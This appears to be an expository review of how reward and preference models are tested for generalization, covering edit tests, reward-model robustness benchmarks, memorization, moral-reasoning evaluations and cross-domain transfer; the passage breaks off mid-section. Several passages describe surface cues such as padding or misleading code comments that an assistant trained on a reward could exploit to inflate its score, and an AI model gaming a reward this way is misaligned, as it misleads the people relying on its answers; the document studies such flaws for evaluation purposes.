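Very few tests withhold combinations of preferences. SCAN and CFQ withhold combinations of words, and MoralExceptQA relies on its cases being too odd to have appeared in training. Delphi's training experiment comes closest, but it pooled many people's judgments. A more informative test would give a system one person's judgments of most cells in a grid, then compare its predictions for the rest with that person's answers. There is a similar gap in testing how language models trained to hold several values handle new cases where two of those values conflict.

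Even a well-built test doesn't show why a system failed. Suppose a system predicts that a person would find it acceptable to break a neighbour's window to cheer up a child, and the person disagrees. The system may have the wrong weights, for instance by giving too little weight to the broken window. If so, it should also be too lenient about breaking a window to win a bet, which was in the source data. Testers should therefore check familiar combinations before they interpret errors on new ones.

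If the model's predictions for the familiar combinations are all correct, the most likely source of the error is its rule for combining considerations. The tester can add a term to the model that covers damaging property for a minor benefit, fit it to the person's answer about the window, and see whether it corrects the prediction for a different case, such as scratching a car to cheer up a child. If the term corrects only the prediction about the window, it merely reproduces the answer it was fitted to.

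The scenario may also be so strange that the system misunderstands it. People seldom break windows to cheer up children, and a system might assume that the child is trapped behind the glass. The tester can ask it who owns the window and who would be harmed, or reword the case to rule out a rescue. The tester can also include equally odd combinations that involve no interaction, such as singing in the street to save a life. A system that fails on those too probably has trouble with unusual descriptions in general. The person may also find such cases strange, which is another reason to ask them more than once.

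## Telling a valued feature from a surface cue in text

In a grid of acts and purposes, the tester decides which considerations each case contains. The features of a chat assistant's answers are harder to separate. A longer answer often also has more facts, a politer tone and more headings, so if people prefer it, a reward model can learn to favour length or any of these other features. In CoinRun, researchers could separate two features that occurred together by moving a coin. In text, they have to rewrite the answer, and changing one feature tends to change others.

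### Two errors, and an edit that exposes each

A reward model can give an answer a different reward after a change that people do not care about, or the same reward after a change that they do care about. An edit test checks for these errors by changing only one feature of an answer and comparing the rewards before and after.

Suppose the traveller asks whether the train or the plane from Paris to Marseille emits less carbon, and the assistant correctly replies that the train does. To find out whether the reward model favours length for its own sake, the tester pads this answer with sentences that add nothing, such as a remark that there are many things to consider when planning a trip. To find out whether the model notices mistakes, the tester changes "train" to "plane". Here are some invented results:

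| Version of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 |
| Padded | 2.8 |
| False | 1.7 |

The false answer gets a lower reward than the true one, but the gap is much too small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 means that people would prefer the true answer 57% of the time. If they actually prefer it 95% of the time, the gap should be about 2.9. Padding should have left the reward unchanged, or lowered it if people find padding annoying. If the two effects simply add up, a padded, false answer gets a reward of 2.5, which is higher than the reward for the short, true one. An assistant trained to maximise this reward could learn to pad its answers and would lose little reward when they were false.

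Whether length is a surface cue depends on the person, since a traveller who enjoys chatty answers may prefer the padded one. Edited pairs therefore need an answer key, like any other test cases, and the tester should show at least some of the pairs to the people whose preferences the model is supposed to predict. Researchers often skip this step and decide for themselves which edits should matter.

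### Rewriting each answer twice

Editing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers have language models do it, but the models also change things they were told to leave alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos whatever else it is rewriting. If the reward then goes up, the tester can't tell whether the intended edit or the better spelling caused the increase. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rewriting every answer twice.

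Let R be the reward and y an answer. Re(y, 1) is the answer rewritten to have the feature being tested, and Re(y, 0) is the answer rewritten to lack it. The effect δ for one answer is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

The estimate is the average of δ over all the answers. The formula doesn't use the original's reward. Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both should have clean spelling.

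To check the method where they knew the right result, Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model cared if a film review started with a vowel. It presumably shouldn't. They then added typos, which the model dislikes, but only to reviews that did start with a vowel. Two of the reviews got these rewards:

| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
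| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for one review and 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is close to the true effect.

The second review also shows how an accidental change cancels out. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" to restore the consonant. Both rewrites include the break-up, so it hardly affects the difference between them. Across all the reviews, the two simpler methods became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the double rewrite stayed near zero.

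The proof that this works makes two assumptions. The first is that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the method will count the value of those facts as an effect of length. The second is that accidental changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. The same kind of assumption failed for the neighbour's broken window.

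Reber and colleagues applied the double-rewrite method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of averages gave. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how it was measured. One of the models had been designed to correct several biases in another, including length bias. By this method's estimate, the corrected model had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started penalising complexity by accident.

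The method is cheap (rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60), but someone has to read the rewrites and judge whether they changed the intended feature. It also measures only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues do not establish how an assistant trained on that reward would behave.

### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) focuses on changes that a reward model should ignore. The researchers applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for ranking reward models. Some are fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, some imitate everyday noise, such as typos, and some target a subject such as mathematics or programming. Because many of these edits could make an answer slightly worse, the researchers usually apply the same edit to both answers in a pair and check whether the model still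 ranks the better one first.

They tested ten leading reward models from late 2024. The figures below are for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Put spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Delete one word from the prompt and from each answer | 91% | 89% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and answers | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
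| Swap the formats of right and wrong answers in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Add "bad" to the better program and "good" to the worse one | 93% | 22% |

The mathematics result is good evidence of a surface cue. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under a heading. Swapping these formats doesn't change the mathematics, but it lowered this model's accuracy by more than 20 points. The effect varied a lot between the ten models, and one improved by a point.

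The comments had a larger effect. Labelling both programs "bad" made no difference to this model, but labelling the better one "bad" and the worse one "good" brought its accuracy far below chance. All ten models lost at least 35 points on the second edit.

Other drops are harder to interpret. A Latin "e" and a Cyrillic one look the same to a person, but a computer stores them as different characters. If a model does worse because it can't recognize the disguised words, the drop doesn't show that it rewards the wrong features. Some edits also damage the answers. One transformation turns text into speech and back, and in one of Wu and colleagues' examples it changes the correct answer "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark". A reward model is arguably right to give the changed answer a lower score.

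A stable ranking can also hide an error. If an edit raises the rewards of both answers by two points, the ranking stays the same, but an assistant could still gain two points by making the edit. Wu and colleagues found that some edits with little effect on accuracy changed the rewards drastically.

Their remedy is to train the reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For each answer y with a paraphrase y′ and a target score s, the penalty is

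(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²

where α sets how much the model must avoid reacting to the paraphrase. With α at 10, the drop in accuracy after editing fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary conversations and from 16.6 to 8.7 on harder ones. Most of this improvement came from edits other than paraphrasing, which the model had never seen in training.

The training lowered accuracy on unedited ordinary conversations from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions, editing the pairs now reduced accuracy by less, but the model still did worse on edited pairs than the standard one (73.1% against 75.3%) because its accuracy on unedited pairs was lower. A smaller drop therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has improved. For example, a model that gave every answer the same reward would be unaffected by paraphrasing but unable to distinguish true statements from false ones.

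### Training on both kinds of edit

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a training method that uses edited answers to counter both errors. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

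To teach the model what to ignore, the researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. For instance, they might take a clear and a confusing explanation of carbon offsets and present both as replies to a request for a soup recipe. Neither is any use, so the researchers label the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the penalty for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

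The loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they are 2 points apart, whichever answer is ahead. This method is appealing because nobody has to list the surface cues in advance. Length, formatting and any other difference between the two answers should stop earning a reward when neither answer is relevant.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the results on RewardBench for models that compare two answers directly, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

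| Training | Average | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. The researchers tried three base models with two types of reward model each. Crome scored lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations and on hard chat in three.

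On the Crome team's own reconstruction of reWordBench, Crome raised accuracy by up to 9.1% and came out ahead on 21 of 23 transformations. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower there than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Much of Crome's advantage on edited answers therefore comes from being more accurate on the unedited ones. Training on tied pairs seems to help, since every version that included some kind of tie did better than one trained only on improved and worsened answers.

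Two answers may tie as replies to an unrelated question about soup but not as replies to a question they address, so a model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are bad. Crome also relies on a language model to decide which features should matter. If that model lists "thoroughness" and the traveller wants short answers, Crome will train the reward model to make confident errors about this traveller's preferences.

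### What a reward model memorises

An edit test can only check a cue that someone thought of editing. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, look for cues by asking which comparisons a reward model gets right only if it has already seen them. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, compares models that had a pair of answers in their training data with models that did not:

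memorization = average probability of the person's choice when trained on the pair − average probability when the pair was held out

Suppose someone preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If models trained on that comparison give the choice a probability of 90% and models trained without it give 30%, the memorization score is the difference, 0.6. The models had to memorise this pair because nothing else they learned would have predicted it. If the long answer had won and the probabilities were 97% and 92%, the score would be only 0.05. A pair with probabilities of 40% and 35% would get the same score, so the researchers also analyse the two probabilities separately.

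They trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets of the data. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. They also kept each person's comparisons together, so a model tested on a held-out pair had not been trained on any of that person's comparisons.

The researchers ran this on two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who talked with 21 different language models. They also used part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, with all the answers written by one language model. Language models labelled each answer for 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused a request. A small network then estimated how much each feature contributed to the results, along with facts about the people and conversations.

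Which model wrote the answer was the strongest influence on memorization in PRISM. The reward models had no labels showing who wrote each answer, but they could evidently detect writing style, and they gave higher scores to the styles of models that people tended to like. When someone preferred an answer from an unpopular model, reward models often got that pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

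In Community Alignment, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people came from a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education, so the gap may reflect when they joined. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, and treat the gap as an artefact of how the dataset was put together. But education and recruitment wave almost coincide in these data, just as price and emissions did on the traveller's ten trips. Less educated people may want different answers, in which case the models failed to predict a real difference in preferences.

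Length and complexity affected the models' predictions more on unseen pairs than on training pairs. The models tended to predict that the longer or more complex answer would win, and could fit the exceptions only by memorizing them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs often had a very short winning answer, sometimes a single word.

Compliance showed a similar pattern. The models easily predicted when people would prefer an answer that did what they asked, but did substantially worse when people preferred a refusal. In PRISM, several features related to refusing, such as disclaimers, were associated with more memorization.

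The models also memorised pairs in which someone strongly preferred one answer. The stronger the preference, the better the models did on pairs they had trained on, but they did hardly any better on new pairs with strong preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead use general rules to judge obvious cases and memorise only close ones.

These results are associations, so they can't show that length itself drives the reward. Long answers also tend to be more complex and more compliant. The double-rewrite experiments, which change length more directly, found a smaller effect than simple comparisons suggested. The two studies used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other. The obvious next step is to run edit tests on the cues that the memorization study identified.

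Verhoeven and colleagues ran their main experiment on a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They trained it for three passes through the data, even though its accuracy on new pairs peaked after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorization. The individual scores are also noisy because each pair has only five held-out results. In a smaller-scale check on a 3-billion-parameter model, with eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair, memorization was slightly higher and the same features mattered most. They do not extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters, and most leading reward models are much larger than the ones they tested.

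### Does a right verdict show a right reason?

A reward model that has memorised an exception gives the right verdict without having learned the person's reason for it. The same problem arises with moral judgments, because a language model's training data probably includes many discussions of any well-known dilemma. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate.

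UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where Joshua May teaches, describes the tests that May and his co-authors propose. Testers should write cases that models have not seen, in which guessing the expected answer leads to the wrong one. They should also repeat each case in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple choice and when it was open-ended. Finally, they should change both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday instead of a Tuesday.

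Swapping details is an edit test applied to verdicts. It lets a tester investigate a model's reasons without settling whether the model "understands" lying. If the verdict changes when the lie protects a surprise party and stays the same when the day of the week changes, the model is responding to the right facts in that case. A model whose verdict changes with the day has clearly failed, but passing many such tests doesn't prove that a model will respond to the right facts everywhere.

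Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, also object that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues argue that the usual test cases never require the model to work out what is relevant, because almost everything in them matters. A typical case leaves out details such as the weather and the furniture, uses words like "steal", and ends by asking for a decision.

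Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with members of the public, using 12 published cases and then 12 new ones with less loaded language and the relevant facts buried among irrelevant details. Each respondent had to pick out the relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 people per experiment then judged pairs of responses without knowing which came from a model. Converted from the study's Bradley–Terry estimates, these are the chances that a judge would say the model had identified the relevant features better than the human had:

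| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any of the five tasks with the published cases. With the new cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, but the models and humans were about equal at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. This suggests that the models' main difficulty was noticing the relevant features.

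Irrelevant details may not be the only cause. The new cases were also unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them, and different people wrote the human responses. The researchers used the best of several human responses for each case but only the first response from each model. The judges may also have reacted to style, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Professional philosophers answered the new cases too, and the judges did not rate their answers significantly higher than the public's on any measure. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with these cases, or the judges couldn't recognise when it did. All six models are now well behind the best available, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for what current models can do.

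### A more favourable view

Seth Lazar, one of the researchers behind that experiment, has since argued that some of the pessimism about models' moral reasoning comes from poor testing. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench rather than the buried-details experiment. MoReBench is a 2025 set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, and for each one philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover. Leading models had covered surprisingly few of these points.

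Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. So they also asked models to write checklists. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4's essays scored 68.2% against the philosophers' checklists, but its own checklists covered 88.0% of the philosophers' points. Checklists from the three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0%.

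They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. After language models rewrote these criteria to be more general, the average score for essays rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

This is reasonable evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can tell which ones matter most. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the leading models. Perhaps even small models know most of the relevant considerations, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or perhaps a long list of generic points does well on any case. Scoring a checklist that a model wrote for a different dilemma would help show which explanation is right. The rewritten criteria have a similar drawback, because a more general criterion is usually easier to meet.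 After the rewrite, scores were so close together that a 9-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-5.4.

Others have also defended the models. RIET Lab built a small test of applying moral principles, and its follow-up experiments suggest that the output format and the framing of the task caused many of the low scores. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that doubters try them on their own dilemmas. But someone who types in a dilemma has usually already picked out the facts that matter, and Kilov and colleagues tried to remove that help.

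The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore compatible. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model may list the right considerations when asked for them and still miss them in a messy description. They also acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. They cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

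None of these studies tests whether a model tracks what matters to a particular person. To test this, a researcher could give someone a long, untidy account of a situation, ask for their judgment, then change one detail at a time and ask again. The model would judge the same versions without seeing the person's answers. If the person objects more strongly to a lie when it is told to a friend, but the model's verdict changes only when the lie gets longer, the model has missed that friendship matters to this person and has responded to an irrelevant change in length.

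## Learning in some domains and testing in others

Testers can change the whole subject of a case, whereas an edit test changes only one detail. They estimate a preference from some domains, freeze the estimate, and score its predictions in a domain they took no data from. A domain can be a topic, a group of people or a dataset, as long as the tester treats it as one unit. For example, the assistant might learn a preference from the traveller's choices of train journeys, hotels and hire cars, then predict which heating system they would choose.

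Testing an inferred preference in a new domain changes too much at once to show what caused a failure. But a tester who repeats the test across many domains learns how large the errors tend to be, and can forecast the error in the next domain. Economists have worked out how to do this for choices between gambles.

### Forecasting the error in the next domain

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) collects 44 datasets in which people put a value on simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of winning $10. Someone who finds this lottery exactly as good as a sure $3 has a certainty equivalent of $3. Each dataset came from a different group of people, and the paper treats each group as a domain.

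They define a method's transfer error as its average error in a new domain after training only on others. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also report two ratios:

normalized transfer error = transfer error / lowest error any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new domain

transfer deterioration = transfer error / the same method's error when fitted to the new domain

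Suppose a model trained elsewhere has an average error of $6 in a new domain. If researchers fitted it to that domain instead, its average error would be $4, and the best available method's would be $3. The model's normalized transfer error is 6/3, or 2, and its transfer deterioration is 6/4, or 1.5. Transfer deterioration is the better guide to whether collecting data in the new domain is worthwhile.

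The forecast is based on how the errors rank. Suppose a tester has measured a finished model's error in nine domains and wants an upper limit for its error in a tenth. If the domains are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to turn up in any order, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest. The tenth therefore exceeds all the others with probability 1/10, or less if errors can tie for the largest. This makes the largest of the nine errors an upper limit that holds at least 90% of the time. With n measured domains, the limit fails with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The argument applies even if the model is poor, and whatever distribution the errors follow.

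Usually, though, the training data has to come from the same domains. The tester can train on each of the nine in turn and test on the other eight, which gives 72 errors. Adding the new domain as a tenth would bring the total to 90. The largest of those 90 errors comes from training on one domain and testing on another, and the new domain is equally likely to be any of the ten, so there is an 80% chance that it is neither of those two. If it is neither, the largest error is already among the 72, and the error in the new domain can't exceed it. The guarantee drops from 90% to 80% because the new domain could now be either the training domain or the test domain in the largest error.

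Andrews and colleagues prove a general version. If the model trains on r of the n domains, and the tester sets the limit at quantile τ of the observed errors, then

P(error in the new domain ≤ the limit) ≥ τ × (n − r) / (n + 1)

When τ is 1, the upper limit is the largest observed error. With 44 domains, one of them used for training, and τ set to 0.95, the upper limit holds at least 0.95 × 43/45 = 90.8% of the time. A matching lower limit has the same guarantee, so both limits hold together at least 81% of the time.

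### Flexible algorithms and economic models

The researchers used these intervals to compare two economic models with two flexible algorithms. In the first model, expected utility, people weight the value of each prize by its probability, and an extra dollar can matter less to someone who already has more. In the second, cumulative prospect theory, people also treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on similar lotteries in the data.

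When the researchers trained and tested within a single domain, using the same group of people, each algorithm had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's.

The economic models predicted better across domains. The 81% interval for normalized transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The lower ends match, so the two methods did about equally well when transfer was easy, but the random forest's errors were much larger when transfer went badly.

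New lotteries were a likelier problem for the algorithms than new people. Andrews and colleagues compared the methods on samples from 30 countries, in nearly all of which people had valued the same 27 lotteries. The intervals for transfer error were almost identical for all the methods, so the algorithms transferred to new people about as well as the economic models did.

In one of their examples, an expected-utility model and a decision tree both learn only that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. The tree can fit this by predicting $3 for everything. It then predicts $3 for a lottery that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, even though the smallest prize is $10. The expected-utility model predicts just under $11, and the right answer in the example is $11.

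Narrow training data widened the gap between the random forest's error and prospect theory's. In three of the 44 domains, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the training data came from one of these domains, the random forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times otherwise. Training on three domains instead of one reduced the economic models' advantage.

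The survey *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites a related 2019 result that, in new settings, models built on an explicit theory of choice produced better advice about cash payments to families than black-box methods did.

If a formula with a weight for emissions is right, it can predict the traveller's choices at prices the assistant has never seen, while a list of similar trips may contain nothing close enough. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain choices between gambles, so its success with gambles does not show that a simple formula would transfer equally well from train journeys to heating.

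### One person's choices in a hidden domain

The lottery study predicts how a group behaves, and gives everyone in it the same prediction. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) comes closer to predicting a particular person's behaviour. Its data cover 1,000 American adults who each completed 26 tasks in eight domains, including gambles, waiting for money, losses, and sharing money with others. Each task is a list of choices between two options, and the row where someone switches from one option to the other shows how much they value each.

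Aguiar hid all of a person's choices in one domain and had a model predict them from that person's choices in other domains. The model was Google's TabFM, a network that fills in missing entries in a table without changing its weights. Its average error in predicting the switching row was 17% smaller than the error from guessing the median answer.

Aguiar then shuffled the visible choices between people, so that each task kept the same mix of answers but no row of the table came from one real person. The gain disappeared, which is good evidence that TabFM was using something consistent about each individual, not just a better estimate of what people typically do.

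TabFM did have some information about the hidden domain, because for each task it also received the answers of 100 other people. From these it could learn, for example, how caution with gambles relates to patience. This still counts as transfer for the person it predicts, who gave no evidence in that domain. Transfer would be harder in a domain where nobody has answered yet. Several of the eight domains are also closely related, since at least five involve gambles. Hiding one of those leaves at least four others visible.

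In a stricter version, Aguiar used no outcomes from the hidden domain to fit a single rule that turned TabFM's internal representation into choices. The rule came within two rows of the person's answer 63% of the time, compared with 40% for predicting the median answer and 71% for TabFM. The representation still drew on the other people's answers, so only the rule had to transfer to the hidden domain without them.

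### Could the model have fitted anything?

If a model could have fitted any set of choices, its fit to the traveller's choices is weak evidence that it captures what they want. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measure this flexibility by testing a method on artificial data. They generate random rules for valuing lotteries, requiring that the value lie between the lottery's smallest and largest prize and not fall when a prize or the chance of the larger prize goes up. They fit the method to the values a rule gives a sample of lotteries, then test how well it predicts the values of others.

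restrictiveness = the method's average error on the artificial rules / a baseline's average error on the same rules

The baseline values each lottery at its average payout. A restrictiveness near 0 means the method can imitate almost any rule, and a value near 1 means it does little better than the baseline. The researchers compare this with completeness, which measures how well the method predicts real people's behavior. A completeness of 1 means the method improves on the baseline as much as a very flexible benchmark does.

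The data were valuations of 25 lotteries by 179 people. In two of the methods, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a prediction program, either without running any code or as an agent that could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. The two methods had almost identical completeness, at 0.988 and 0.989 respectively. But with 100 training lotteries, the method without code execution had a restrictiveness of 0.328, and the agent's was only 0.025. A version of prospect theory with two adjustable parameters predicted people's valuations nearly as well as either method, with a restrictiveness of 0.584. The full version, with three parameters, had a restrictiveness of 0.123.

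The two-parameter version's success is the most informative, because that version would have fitted many other ways of valuing lotteries badly. The agent would have fitted nearly all of them well. This doesn't make the agent's program a bad one, because restrictiveness describes everything a method might have done, including things it had no reason to do with these people. On the real data, the agent and the model without code both chose a formula from the same family as prospect theory in all ten runs. On the artificial data, the model without code kept to that family in 92% of runs and the agent in 10%.

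Fudenberg and colleagues caution that high restrictiveness can also mean that a method is bad at learning, and that the language model may have seen the lottery data, which are public.

Restrictiveness also doesn't measure how well a model transfers. An assistant that always books the cheapest option rules out almost every other pattern of choices, but it would still be wrong about a traveller who cares about emissions. The full version of prospect theory is fairly flexible, yet a close variant of it did well across domains in the lottery study. Restricting a model helps in a new domain only if people follow the remaining rules there.

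### Extreme and probing shifts

Domains can differ much more for reward models than for lotteries. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to judge which of two answers follows an instruction better, and tested them across 69 distribution shifts. "Extreme" shifts moved to a distant topic, a harder version of the task or another language. "Probing" shifts were built to expose particular mistakes, much like conflict cases. In one example, the instruction is to name a barking animal without using capital letters, with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100.

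Reward models built on Meta's LLaMA-30B did well on the extreme shifts, but the probing shifts showed that they had not reliably learned to recognise whether an answer follows instructions. In one extreme shift, a model learned to judge answers about Python programming and then got 84% of US history questions right. On the probing shifts, the models preferred blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt offered money for them. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and shared common human misconceptions.

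Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a baseline that was not trained on judgments. The baseline picks whichever answer is more predictable to the original language model, roughly the one more like ordinary internet text. The reward models tended to do better where this baseline did better (the correlation was 0.7). Overall, they agreed with the baseline more often (70% of test pairs) than with the correct answers (66%).

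The cause is less clear. The models may have used predictability as a surface cue, since the more predictable answer was usually right in the source data. If so, they should have copied more of the baseline's mistakes when the cue had worked better in their source data, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may instead pick up whatever was prominent in the original internet text, such as the manner of an agreeable person, but they call their evidence for this weak.

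Larger models did better on extreme shifts but, on average, no better on probing ones. The researchers kept 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark, and even the best training method scored near or below chance on six of them. The models are long out of date, but the combination of tests is still good because extreme shifts show how far a model's success extends, while probing shifts test whether it succeeds for the right reason.

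### Explicit and implicit reward models

Small differences in how a reward model calculates its score can decide which shifts it survives. An explicit reward model adds a final layer to a language model, which turns its internal representation of the whole answer into a number. An implicit one has no such layer. It comes from a method called direct preference optimization, which trains a language model to produce the preferred answers itself. The reward of an answer y to a prompt x is then

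r(x, y) = β ln( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

where π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. If training made an answer twice as probable, its reward is about 0.69β.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. When they tested the same models on other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 95% of the comparisons. The implicit model was 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 at worst.

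Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separated two sorts of shift. In a token-level shift, the answers mean much the same but use different words. In a domain shift, the subject changes. These are average accuracies for six small language models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
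| General chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse than explicit ones under both token-level shifts, and far worse in mathematics. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on those answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so the implicit models in effect preferred disagreement once the wording changed.

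An implicit reward model computes reward from a language model's next-word probabilities. These must add up to 1, so making one way of agreeing more likely can make another less likely and lower its reward. An explicit reward model instead scores the language model's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues also proved that, for one-word answers and with the internal representations held fixed, an implicit model never exceeds 50% accuracy on words that were not in its training data.

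The third row of the table shows the opposite result, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. Some of those mathematics questions come from RewardBench, where right and wrong solutions are formatted differently, so the implicit models' lead could come partly from formatting. Whatever the cause, the result counts against a general ranking of the two kinds. Lin and colleagues mostly trained and tested on different collections of chat answers and summaries, which may be why they found the implicit kind worse in almost every case. Neither kind did much better than guessing when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code.

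### Weak teachers and strong students

Le and colleagues measured the fall from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, described near the start, while studying how a strong model learns preferences from a weaker judge. Such learning may be necessary because people may not be able to judge the work of very capable AI systems reliably. The researchers used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher learned from half of a dataset's labels and then relabelled the other half, and the student saw only the teacher's labels.

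They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student trained on one dataset, and the researchers tested it on that dataset's held-out pairs and on the other two in its category. They did all this with two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Three scores, in points of pairwise accuracy, summarise each result:

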